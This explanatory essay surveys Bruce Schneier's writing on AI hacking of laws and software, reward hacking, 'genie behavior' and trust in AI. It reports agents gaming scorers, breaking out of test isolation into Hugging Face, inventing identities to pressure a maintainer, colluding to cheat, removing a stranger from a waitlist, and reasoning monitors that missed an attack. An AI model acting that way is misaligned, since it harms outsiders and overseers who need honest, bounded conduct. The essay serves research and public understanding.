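# Bruce Schneier on artificial intelligence: hacking, trust and catastrophic risk

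## What Schneier means by a hack, and how AI changes it

Bruce Schneier is an American cryptographer and security writer. He is a fellow and lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, and he has published a monthly newsletter since 1998 and a blog since 2004. In *Bruce Schneier's A Hacker's Mind* (2023), a review on the blog Pluralistic, the novelist Cory Doctorow counts Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* (1994) among the standard texts on cryptography and credits him with the phrase "security theater", for measures that look protective and achieve nothing. Since 2021 Schneier has written more and more about artificial intelligence.

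He also popularized the phrase "security mindset", which means the habit of looking at any system and asking how someone could make it fail or abuse it. An Associated Press review, *Digital Tech Advances, AI Spur Hacking of Society*, gives an example. The reviewer was out running with a bulky letter to mail, but the post office was closed and he had no stamps. To avoid carrying the letter for six miles, he dropped it in the mailbox anyway, knowing that it would be sent back to the return address for free. Someone with the security mindset would notice that the post office delivers unpaid mail to whatever return address is on the envelope, and would wonder whether anyone checks that the sender lives there.

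Schneier applied this habit to society at large in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), a long essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, and then in the book *A Hacker's Mind*, published in February 2023 (he sometimes dates it to 2022). In both he applies the word "hacking" to every system of rules and asks what happens when AI systems start looking for the hacks.

### The definition, tried on the tax code

Schneier's 2021 essay defines a hack as a clever exploitation of a system that subverts the system's rules or norms at the expense of some other part of it. The essay also defines it more briefly as something the system allows but which is "unintended and unanticipated by its designers." Schneier admits that this is subjective. The book keeps the idea, which Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* paraphrases as subverting the goals of a system, for profit, without breaking it. Schneier changed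 "unintended" to "unwanted" in his August 2026 keynote at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas, which he later published as *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026). Designers sometimes change their minds about what they want. For example, dunking in basketball and the bank certificate of deposit both began as hacks.

Schneier's favorite example is the tax code because it resembles a program. The input is a year's financial information and the output is the amount owed. The US tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000, so there are many places where mistakes can occur.

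Many of those mistakes are of no use to anyone. Congress drafted the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 in haste, and a typo put military death benefits in the wrong category of income. As a result, bereaved families received surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier calls this only a bug, because nobody could use it to pay less tax.

The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" is a bug that companies could use, and that makes it a vulnerability. An American technology company assigns its intellectual property to a subsidiary abroad, shifts profits through a combination of Irish and Dutch companies, and moves the cash to a tax haven. No single legislature wrote this loophole. It arises where the tax laws of several countries meet, and Google and Apple both profited from it. (Schneier's figure of nearly $200 billion in lost US tax for 2017 is an estimate for corporate avoidance in general, not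 for this scheme.)

The 2017 act also provides an example of a hack and its patch. It capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018 onward, so some taxpayers tried to prepay their 2018 bills in 2017 and deduct them under the old rule. On December 27, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, announced that taxpayers could deduct these payments only if the taxes were both assessed and paid in 2017. Schneier reports that this ruled out the trick most of the time.

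Lobbyists also plant loopholes in laws on purpose. Schneier compares these to backdoors that a programmer might hide in software, and classes them as hacks of the lawmaking process.

### Where unlawful acts fall

Schneier writes in the Belfer Center essay that hacking is not cheating, because a hacker follows the rules while defeating their purpose. Yet his first worked example of a hack is a crime. In 2017 the Chinese military used a flaw in the software package Apache Struts to enter the network of the credit bureau Equifax, found passwords that gave access to further parts of it, and took the personal data of 147 million people over four months. His Volkswagen example also blurs the distinction. The company's engineers programmed cars to recognize an emissions test and run the pollution controls fully only during the test. Schneier calls this cheating and, a few lines later, a hack.

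The two statements are consistent if we specify which system allows the hack. In the keynote, Schneier says that a software hack "follows the logic of code" but does something the programmers did not want. The code on Equifax's server allowed the intrusion, although criminal law did not. Volkswagen's cars passed the test procedure but broke the emissions rules. An act can therefore be a hack of one system and an offense under another, and "allowed" means "legal" only when the system being hacked is the law. On this reading, tax evasion is not a hack, because a person who hides income breaks the tax code. Not all readers keep to this distinction. Doctorow, for example, lists tax evasion, fraud and political corruption among the hacks of the powerful.

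As the property-tax episode shows, nobody knows for certain what a statute permits until an official or a judge has ruled, whereas running a program shows at once what its code permits. The IRS in effect told most of the people who had prepaid that their deduction had never been available. A legal hack is therefore partly a bet on how the law will be interpreted, and this matters a good deal for what AI can do with one.

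In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), Schneier complains that the press now uses "hacking" too loosely, for nearly any unintended behavior by an AI system.

### Speed, scale and scope

Computers changed hacking before AI did, and Schneier groups the changes under speed, scale and scope. His example of speed is high-frequency trading, which is ordinary stock trading at superhuman speed and which the designers of the early markets never planned for. For scale he points to DoNotPay, an automated service that by 2021 had helped to overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets in cities such as London and New York. Scope concerns where software is used, and a hack does more damage once the software helps decide bail, loans and hiring. He later added sophistication, because a machine can handle more variables at once than a person can.

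AI adds the ability to search for new hacks, whereas high-frequency traders run strategies that people thought up. Finding a new hack has always taken a person with expertise, time, creativity and some luck, and people also worry about their reputations and punishment. Schneier expects AI to remove most of these limits at once.

An AI can hack a system by accident, when it does what someone said and not what they meant. Schneier considers this the more dangerous case because nobody may notice. It can also happen deliberately. Someone could give a model the tax codes of every industrialized country and ask for ways to pay less, or give it the world's financial regulations, live market data and the news, and ask for the maximum legal profit. In the keynote, he expects this to happen first in finance, because its rules are already close to algorithms, then in tax, and later in regulation and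 legislative procedure. For a while, models would propose loopholes, and attorneys and accountants would decide which ones work.

Schneier thinks people are already using AI to find loopholes. In a Guardian essay of May 2026, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he was "confident" that the major investment banks were doing so in secret; by August he only suspected it. He gave no evidence either time. A bank that found a new loophole would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence against his claim.

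Schneier is more certain that the rich and powerful gain the most from hacks. A private person who finds a tax trick might make a few thousand dollars from it, while an investment bank and its clients could make billions. *A Hacker's Mind* adds this emphasis on power to the essay's argument. In a review of the book, Wendy M. Grossman quotes the line "The rich are better at hacking." Their advantages are resources, allies and access.

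### Patching the law

A software company can repair a flaw in days, but amending a tax code generally takes years, and it is often unclear whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authority should do it. Lobbyists can also block a repair. They have persuaded legislators to keep the carried-interest loophole, a US tax dodge, for decades, although several administrations tried to close it. Schneier worries mostly about volume. Tax rulings and court cases roughly keep up with the loopholes that human accountants invent, but in *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), a short version of his essay, he wrote that the IRS could not cope with dozens of newly discovered loopholes, let alone thousands.

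His main defense is to use the same tools first. A software maker can run a flaw-finding model on its product before release, and by 2026 this was becoming routine. A legislator, a watchdog group or a reporter could do the same with the text of a bill. Existing laws would remain exposed, so he expects a dangerous transition, during which he wants institutions that can respond to a hack quickly. The book lists more defenses, and Grossman mentions hardening and simplifying systems, reassessing threats as they change, and limiting the damage a hack can do. The Associated Press reviewer reports a proposal for a "hacking governance system" that governments would have to set up to handle both deliberate and accidental hacks by AI.

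Schneier has become less confident that defense will win. In 2021 he wrote that for tax law, as for software, "defense will prevail in the end." By 2026 his view was that "maybe" it will come out ahead.

One reason to doubt these remedies is that they depend on governments, which the powerful also hack. In his review, Doctorow notes that a rich taxpayer can lobby for a loophole, get Congress to cut the budget for tax inspectors, or have Congress legalize a dubious scheme retroactively before a judge can throw it out. The powerful would presumably lobby a body set up to govern hacks, too. Schneier can hardly deny this, since he quotes the legal scholar Julie Cohen in the book: "Power interprets regulation as damage, and routes around it." Doctorow likes the book, but he thinks it is better at explaining where the problems come from than at laying out a program for fixing them.

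Schneier concedes that scanning a bill for loopholes does not guarantee they will be fixed, but he says it brings them into the debate before anyone has exploited them. In the keynote he calls the matter less a technical problem than "a capitalism problem or a democracy problem", and says that we must learn to govern at the speed of technology. He does not explain how a legislature already under pressure from lobbyists would do this.

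The argument that publicity helps close loopholes is stronger than it looks, but only for new loopholes. The carried interest loophole is well known and remains open. A loophole in a pending bill may have no beneficiaries to defend it, unless a lobbyist put it there, and cheap AI scanning would let newspapers find loopholes that previously only banks could afford to look for.

### What language models did to ambiguity

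In 2021 Schneier thought loosely worded rules were easier for people to hack, because they leave more open to interpretation, but harder for AI to hack, because a machine needs the rules, the goal and some feedback in a form it can compute. He predicted full employment for tax lawyers for the foreseeable future and described ambiguity as a near-term defense.

Language models take ordinary prose as input, which undercuts the reasoning behind the second view, though that reasoning held up at first. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that simulates tax planning and can expose loopholes, provided that someone first turns the law into formal rules. Language models were supposed to do that translation, but even the larger ones were not good enough at it, much as Schneier would have expected. A few months later, in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger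 and Van Durme (2025) had language models work on tax strategies directly. The models were asked to check strategies, fill in the gaps in partial ones and devise complete ones, and one model came up with a strategy that appears to be new.

Sadler and Sherburn got a weaker result in *Legal Zero-Days* (2025). They tested six leading models on puzzles that legal experts had built from altered legislation, and even the best model had modest success. The name comes from software, where a zero-day is a flaw that the developer does not yet know about. According to Diakopoulos's summary in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (2026), a legal zero-day must take effect before any court can act and must be slow to fix, so the definition includes Schneier's worry about patching.

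Those were the models of 2025. In October 2026, Ringe and Folkerts (2026) reported in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* that language models had found a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law. As far as Ringe and Folkerts know, none had been recorded before. One case involves the rule that when the German parliament authorizes the government to issue a regulation, the regulation must cite the statutory provision it rests on. The constitution requires this, and anything the cited provision does not cover is void. In July 2026 the government amended its regulation on occupational diseases to make an expert council's papers confidential. It cited subsection 1 of the relevant paragraph, but the power to make rules about the council is in subsection 1a. The confidentiality rule may therefore be void, and the papers open to anyone who asks.

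That is a real find in a text written for people, which nobody had to translate into code first. It is also law at its least ambiguous, since a citation is either there or missing. The German cases are good evidence that prose is no longer a barrier to machines, but much weaker evidence that models can exploit vagueness as a good tax lawyer does. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, argues that machines' literalness is an advantage in this work because they take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them.

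Reading a rule literally helps less in front of a judge. Ringe and Folkerts note that courts absorb most exploits through interpretation. Ambiguity still protects the rules here because it lets a court reject a reading that defeats a rule's purpose. Smart contracts, which are agreements written as programs that run automatically, are carried out without a judge interpreting them first. Researchers collected 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and used them to test AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps. Schneier, who thinks smart contracts are "a dumb idea", commented on his blog, Schneier on Security, that a human process is a security feature. His 2021 defense therefore survives in part, but it now depends on the judge rather than on AI's trouble with the text. It would also weaken if exploits arrived faster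 than courts could hear them. In *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026), Schneier says of the German work that it is "still in its early stages" and definitely coming.

### The forecasts about software

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged a hacking contest for machines. One hundred teams entered, and seven systems reached the final at the DEF CON hacking convention. They had ten hours to find flaws in software that nobody had analyzed before, attack one another through those flaws and patch themselves. Mayhem, a system from a Pittsburgh team, won. It then entered the convention's contest for human teams and came last. Schneier guessed in 2021 that AI would routinely beat the humans in less than a decade, because only the machines would improve every year. He thought fully autonomous attacks were still years off.

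Five years on, Schneier looks most right about software. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first withheld from general release because of its skill at finding flaws. His guess was about contests, and a browser in daily use is a harder test than software written for a game. Schneier notes in his May essay that Britain's AI Security Institute judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

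Attackers have the same tools. In *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (2026), Schneier quotes a summary that describes AI agents doing the reconnaissance, break-in and data theft while people chose the targets and reviewed important results. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any person choosing that step.

At DEF CON the next month, Schneier said that AI systems now find and exploit software flaws largely on their own and are improving "scarily fast." He still expects defenders to win in the long run, because a patched flaw is gone for good. He is more pessimistic about the short run, because exploiting a flaw seems easier than fixing it and many systems never receive a patch. He treats deliberate backdoors separately, as an arms race between AI that hides them and AI that looks for them.

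Schneier is calmer about cryptography, his original field. When the cryptographer Matthew Green warned that AI might vastly outdo people at breaking ciphers, Schneier replied in an October post, *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026), that he had more faith in cryptographers' habit of over-engineering. On November 30, amid rumors of a breakthrough, he wrote in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that a publishable result is a long way from one that breaks real traffic. He considered public-key systems, which rest on clean mathematics, more exposed than symmetric ciphers. Among public-key systems, he considered the new lattice-based ones more exposed than RSA, which dates from the 1970s.

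Anthropic published its results the same day, and they concerned lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, found that the new attack does not break the US standards, though it expects the attack to improve. This is close to what Schneier wrote, but his ranking of the older systems looks less well supported. The Record (December 2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, reported that US officials saw no immediate and widespread threat but had urged a faster switch away from the cryptography now in use because of separate, unpublished discoveries about it.

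## AI systems that do what was said and not what was meant

Schneier worries more about hacks nobody asks for than about those people request, as when someone asks a model for tax loopholes and will recognize a hack when it finds one. His reasons for expecting unrequested hacks, in his 2021 Belfer Center essay, start with how people make requests of each other.

### From a cup of coffee to a hack

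Schneier calls human goals "always underspecified", because nobody can list all the conditions and exceptions that apply to a request. If he asks for coffee, he expects a cup from the nearest pot or the shop on the corner, and he does not need to rule out a truckload of raw beans, a plantation in Costa Rica or a cup snatched from a stranger. People know how the world works and usually act in good faith, so they fill the gaps themselves.

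He argues that an AI system lacks this background and also considers more kinds of solution than a person would. Some of those solutions will satisfy the goal as stated but defeat its purpose, which AI researchers call reward hacking. In one soccer simulation, a system that was supposed to score against a goalkeeper instead kicked the ball out of bounds, because the goalkeeper then had to throw it back in and left the goal undefended. In 2018, a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture rewarded it for not hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back.

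A designer who sees such a trick can rule it out, but Schneier answers that there will always be another that nobody foresaw. This shows that a hack is always possible but doesn't establish that one is likely. Requests between people are just as incomplete and mostly turn out fine, so the argument depends on the premise that AI lacks context. That was plainly true of the vacuum, which had only a signal from its sensors. It is less obvious for a language model, which was trained on a great deal of text about coffee. Schneier treats a badly chosen reward in training and a vague request to a finished model as one problem, though the errors occur at different stages.

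### How a hack could stay hidden

Programmers will notice a driverless car that keeps its speed up by spinning in circles. Schneier is more concerned about hacks with subtle effects. His example is Volkswagen's emissions software, although human engineers wrote it without AI. The software cut emissions when it detected a test, but in normal driving the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cheating went undetected for over ten years, until scientists at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road.

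If a cheat can stay hidden in ordinary code for that long, one in a neural network could stay hidden longer, because even the network's makers often cannot tell how it reached a result. The engineers also knew they were cheating, so any of them could have confessed. Schneier thinks an AI told to maximize performance and pass the test might find the same trick without recognizing it as cheating.

Investigators can now read the reasoning that AI agents write out as they work, an advantage the Volkswagen scientists lacked. This advantage is limited. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and it reported three. In August it found a fourth, from January. It also tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed the worst incident because the reasoning led them to treat the systems under attack as simulated.

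### The Genie coefficient

Schneier now calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish exactly as worded. In July 2026, he and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a way to measure it. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* defines the coefficient as a measure of how far an AI's actions depart from the user's request. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

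They distinguish two types of genie. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, misreads the request. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the user's phone number. A "golem" genie, named after the clay guardian of Prague, does what the user wanted but causes damage in the process. Asked to buy a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd out everyone else in the queue. Both faults can occur in a single task. Ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures, do not count, nor do cases where an outsider tricks the system.

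The standard is the "reasonable person" that courts use. Human judges would have to decide whether the system acted on the request as such a person would have understood it. The test tasks should contain tempting shortcuts, and some should have no honest solution. Schneier and Raghavan also want testers to run each model inside several harnesses. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that controls which tools it can use and how freely it may act, so a model that is safe in one may be dangerous in another. Anthropic's findings support this. Its three main incidents happened with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three.

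Schneier and Raghavan want to score a system by its worst behavior and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also check whether the system does its job, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing or by asking endless questions. They give no formula. The table below is an invented example in which three agents each receive twenty tasks. A trivial misreading, such as ordering a box of pens when the user meant one pen, scores 1 point, and breaking into a company's database scores 100.

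| Agent (invented) | Plain count of failures | Harm-weighted score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes eight trivial misreadings | 8 | 8 | 20 of 20 |
| Commits one grave intrusion | 1 | 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 of 20 |

An unweighted count ranks the agent that broke into a database well above the one that ordered too many pens. Weighting by harm reverses their order, and would do so at any weight above 8. The useless agent ranks first on both scores. The completion rate shows that this agent is useless but does not distinguish between the other two. People would mostly argue about the weights, because someone has to decide how many wrong orders are as bad as one break-in.

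EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a newsletter post, objects that people have discussed intent and tried to measure it since ChatGPT appeared. Schneier and Raghavan had already cited some of this work and said that nothing ties it together, so the dispute is mainly about how new the idea is. The practical difficulty of containing the test seems more serious. Their benchmark calls for real tools, real temptation and some impossible tasks, all inside an isolated copy of a real system. In July 2026, the isolation failed during an OpenAI test that had most of these features.

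### The incidents of July 2026

The OpenAI test measured how well models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company had switched off the safety filters and meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents reached it anyway, and about 700 of them took part in a days-long break-in at Hugging Face. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan explained that the AI took the goal of a high score literally and went to get the answers. They wrote that filters for bad instructions would not have helped because "the instructions were fine." In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), Schneier wrote that the model "didn't understand the difference" between solving the puzzles and stealing someone else's solutions.

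Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in a security exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

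AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. After reading the exact prompt, which AISI published, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models "didn't break any rules" and had found loopholes. That is true only of the rules in the prompt, since GitHub, where the agent approached the maintainer, confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms of service.

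Genie behavior also occurs outside the laboratory. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) relays the story of an Australian named Andrew, who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent reported that it had removed the person in first place as a test. Schneier says he used to present this kind of example as a hypothetical in talks.

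### What the agents were after

Schneier wrote his two essays on Hugging Face before outsiders had examined the agents' records. On August 26, investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, published their findings from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), contradicts him on two points and corrects him on a third.

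The instructions did limit each agent to exploiting one particular flaw, and said that any other approach would fail. The agents also often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were in fact impossible by the permitted route. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators analyzed, about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and only about 30 were mainly trying to steal answers.

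Wijk and colleagues used AI models to sort this material and did not check the motives in detail, so the proportions are rough. The agents' own words still show that at least some of them understood the difference between solving a task and cheating on it.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify any that had cheated, but OpenAI ran no such check. The agents put days of work into satisfying a scorer they had partly imagined, while disregarding the limit in their instructions.

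*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, looked for this tendency under controlled conditions. It tested snapshots of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, taken at different points in a training run without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and the users or developers wanted another. They then compared copies that had learned opposite things about the grader. If the copies' behavior differed in line with what they had learned, their beliefs about the grader were causing the difference.

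Later snapshots of o3 followed the grader's wishes more than earlier ones did on several tasks. Late snapshots even broke promises to be honest when they believed the grader cared more about finishing the task. A clearer request would do little to change such a model's behavior, because the model gives more weight to the grader's wishes than to the user's. The researchers had planted the beliefs, and o3 is now an old model, so the result shows that training can produce this aim but not how strong it is in the models people use today.

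Anthropic's evidence is more mixed. In its four incidents, a configuration error gave the models internet access, although their prompts said they had none and did not specify which systems were in bounds. That is a clear case of an underspecified goal, and in July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had judged the conduct misaligned because the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless about harm.

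When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when they added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. Schneier's account predicts the Opus result, since supplying the missing condition improved the behavior. His account also fits Anthropic's finding that none of the models had goals beyond the exercise.

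The genie account therefore works well for cases where the request didn't state the limit, as with AISI's prompt, Opus 4.7 and perhaps the gym class. It explains Hugging Face poorly, because there the agents ignored a limit stated in the request. However, Schneier's 2021 argument can explain how a model might come to do that, since a reward in training is also a kind of wish. A developer who wants an honest problem-solver but rewards high scores is in the same position as the programmer who rewarded his vacuum for not hitting its sensors. The developer has left honesty out of the reward, and a user cannot correct that by wording a request more carefully.

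Schneier and Raghavan mention that some models learn in training that they can win by cheating. Their coefficient would reflect the resulting behavior, but a score alone would not show whether to change the prompt, the harness or the training.

Many of the agents in the Hugging Face affair risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help other agents cheat. The genie comparison does not explain this, because a genie bound to one person's wish has no reason to put that wish at risk to help others. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate, which may be part of the explanation.

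In their July essay, Schneier and Raghavan also predicted that AI systems would get better at avoiding genie behavior, and some early evidence supports this. In simulated replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer Anthropic models. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the replay was a simulation.

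### Does AI miss the unstated context?

In September, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) went further in *AIs as Modern Genies* and wrote that understanding the vast unstated context of a request "is not yet among [AI's] skills". They meant the caveats that no one says aloud because an ordinary person would already know them.

The summer's incidents are hard to reconcile with this. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent suggested to the others that they email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The investigators do not mention any instruction about email. In the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged it in public, which required a fair idea of what people would object to.

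The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the record. The copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack. The model was able to recognize those signs, but something about pursuing the task interfered.

An exercise with a fictional target also produced a failure of the kind Raghavan and Schneier describe. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it was targeting was real. Instead of calling the client first, as a human contractor would have, it assumed it was allowed to target the company because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional one.

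It is fair to say that models do not reliably act on unstated context, but the claim that they cannot recognize it goes too far. The difference affects the remedy, because a system that does not recognize a limit needs someone to state it, while one that recognizes the limit and carries on needs different training or a harness that stops it.

### Who answers for a genie

On September 30, Schneier objected to news stories about AI "going rogue", because the phrase shifts responsibility away from whoever gave the instructions, which is often an AI company. He had used the phrase in one of his own headlines in August. One of his examples was stories that OpenAI agents had "hacked" an Australian government health agency. The agents had probed the site for flaws without success, then got around a block to download a file that was already public. He accepts that AI systems sometimes attack others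 on their own, but is much more worried about human hackers who use AI.

In July, though, Schneier and Raghavan had proposed that when a system violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, this is "the AI's misbehavior, not the user's." They compared this to the way criminal courts consider what a defendant meant to do. Their proposal excuses the person who gives the instruction, whom the September complaint holds responsible.

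The complaint about "going rogue" and the July proposal are compatible in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI both wrote the instructions and built the models. They conflict when different parties do these things. AISI gave Mythos 5 its task and left internet access open, but Anthropic had trained the model. The complaint puts responsibility on AISI, while the proposal puts it on the model, which cannot pay damages. The proposal would likewise excuse Andrew, and the person who lost a place in the gym class would have nobody to hold responsible.

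Chris Heinz, a reader who commented on the July proposal, rejected it outright. He argued that people know these systems are unreliable, so anyone who chooses to use one should answer for the result, just as a builder who uses substandard steel cannot plead that the bridge was not meant to collapse. Another reader, who commented on the Schneier and Raghavan essay about Hugging Face under the name Lambda, argued that users have little reason to control the risk from their agents if they can pass it on to strangers, and wondered about mandatory insurance.

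Schneier's two positions are easiest to reconcile if the company that trained the model or set up its harness is responsible for "the AI's misbehavior." He and Raghavan do not say this, but they want policies that require limits in the harness, and someone would have to comply with those policies. The evidence on reward-seeking strengthens the case for including the company that trained the model, since users cannot see or remove such an aim. Users would still be responsible for what they plainly asked for, and for carelessness such as giving an agent access it did not need.

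## Trust in AI systems and in the companies behind them

An AI system can also fail its user while doing what its maker wants. Schneier discusses this problem in *AI and Trust*, a talk he gave at Harvard in September 2023 and published as an essay that November. He makes four claims. Trusting a person one knows is different from trusting strangers and institutions. Conversational AI systems will lead people to confuse the two and treat a service as a friend. The companies that control these systems will exploit the confusion. Finally, governments make it possible to trust strangers, so they must regulate the organizations that build and use AI.

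Schneier (2025) revised the talk, keeping its title, for the April 2025 RSA Conference, a security industry gathering. The journal Communications of the ACM published that version in June.

### A friend and the post office

Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Asking a friend to take a package across town relies on interpersonal trust, which rests on knowing the friend's character and intentions. Someone who pays the post office to deliver it relies on social trust, because they know nothing about the mail carrier and only need to expect that the package will arrive. Either kind of trust is enough for a delivery across town, but only social trust can support a worldwide delivery company.

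In his 2012 book *Liars and Outliers*, Schneier listed four things that make people behave in a trustworthy way: morals, reputation, laws and security technology. He now thinks he missed how different the first two are from the others. Morals and reputation work between people who know each other, while laws and technology also work on strangers. His example is Uber, where driver and passenger can trust each other because the company tracks them both and each rates the other. The example blurs his distinction a little, since a star rating is a kind of reputation. In the 2023 version, he also admits that social trust has a drawback, because systems that run on rules build in bias and ignore context.

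People already confuse the two kinds of trust when they feel loyal to a brand. Schneier writes that corporations behave as badly as the law and concern for their reputations allow, yet they use mascots and chatty social media accounts to seem like friends. He expects AI to worsen this confusion because it talks like a person and will know its users intimately. Many people will also have no choice but to rely on it.

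Schneier says AI should be "agents and not double agents", meaning that it should serve only the user, without secretly working for someone else as well. He says internet services are already double agents, since a search engine helps its user but puts paid links first. A chatbot could do this less visibly. If it recommends an airline, the user cannot tell whether that is the best deal or whether the airline paid the chatbot's maker.

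Schneier raises the airline payment as a question and doesn't claim to have caught a company doing it. In January 2026, he and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist who often writes with him, warned in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) that AI companies were preparing to sell advertising as social media companies do. That supports the premise about motive, but it doesn't show deception, because a clearly labeled advertisement is not a secret.

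### How readily people trust machines

The second premise goes back to "AIs Hacking Us", a section of Schneier's 2021 Belfer Center essay in which he treats the human mind as one more system with vulnerabilities. People use mental shortcuts to recognize other people, so anything with a face or a voice seems to have feelings and intentions. He worried that machines could personalize persuasion and do it at enormous scale, though he didn't think persuasion by a machine was worse in itself than persuasion by a person.

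The essay opens that section with an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues, 2016). A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by, and all 26 followed it.

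Schneier writes that all 26 participants had just watched the robot navigate badly, but Robinette and colleagues say that only half had. He also writes that most people obeyed when the robot pointed to a dark room with no clear exit. That was a small follow-up test in which only two of six students obeyed, according to Science Friday's *If A Robot Offers You A Cookie…*. Two others stood beside the robot waiting for other instructions, and two left the way they had come in.

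The main result surprised the researchers. In earlier computer simulations, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The researchers suspected that time pressure had turned the robot into an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) reports that they also considered more ordinary explanations. The volunteers, mostly students, may have sensed that there was no real danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment.

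The experiment is also weak evidence for Schneier's particular claim. The robot did not converse, and a hidden researcher was steering it. People could follow it without thinking of it as a friend, because it looked like part of the building's safety equipment. The volunteers who had seen it fail and still followed it misjudged its reliability, which is a case of misplaced social trust.

Other cases in the 2021 essay fit the claim better. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that crudely imitated a therapist, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In a later experiment, people judged a computer less harshly when they entered their ratings on that same computer, as if to spare its feelings. In another, people revealed personal facts after a computer displayed obviously invented ones about itself. If people respond this way to primitive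 programs, they are likely to do so with fluent ones, but these cases all predate today's chatbots and cannot show how strong the effect is now.

Schneier uses AIBO, Sony's robot dog, as an example of how a company could profit. Owners in Japan held funerals for their old AIBOs. The model that Sony began selling in 2018 needs the company's cloud storage to function, and the first three years were free. Schneier expected that Sony could charge a lot after that, because by then the owners would be attached to their dogs.

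Schneier thinks companies could avoid this confusion by making their AI less like a person and more like a search engine, but he says they choose not to because the confusion is profitable. Schneier (2026) repeated this on November 30 in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, where he also blamed commercial choices for the way chatbots flatter their users. Oddly, neither version of *AI and Trust* calls for a rule against human-like design, although the 2025 version calls for limits on manipulation.

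### When the AI is reliable

Under Schneier's definitions, people can reasonably trust an AI that behaves reliably, because social trust requires only reliability. He wants AI systems to become services that deserve this trust. People make an error when they conclude from an AI's friendly manner that it is on their side.

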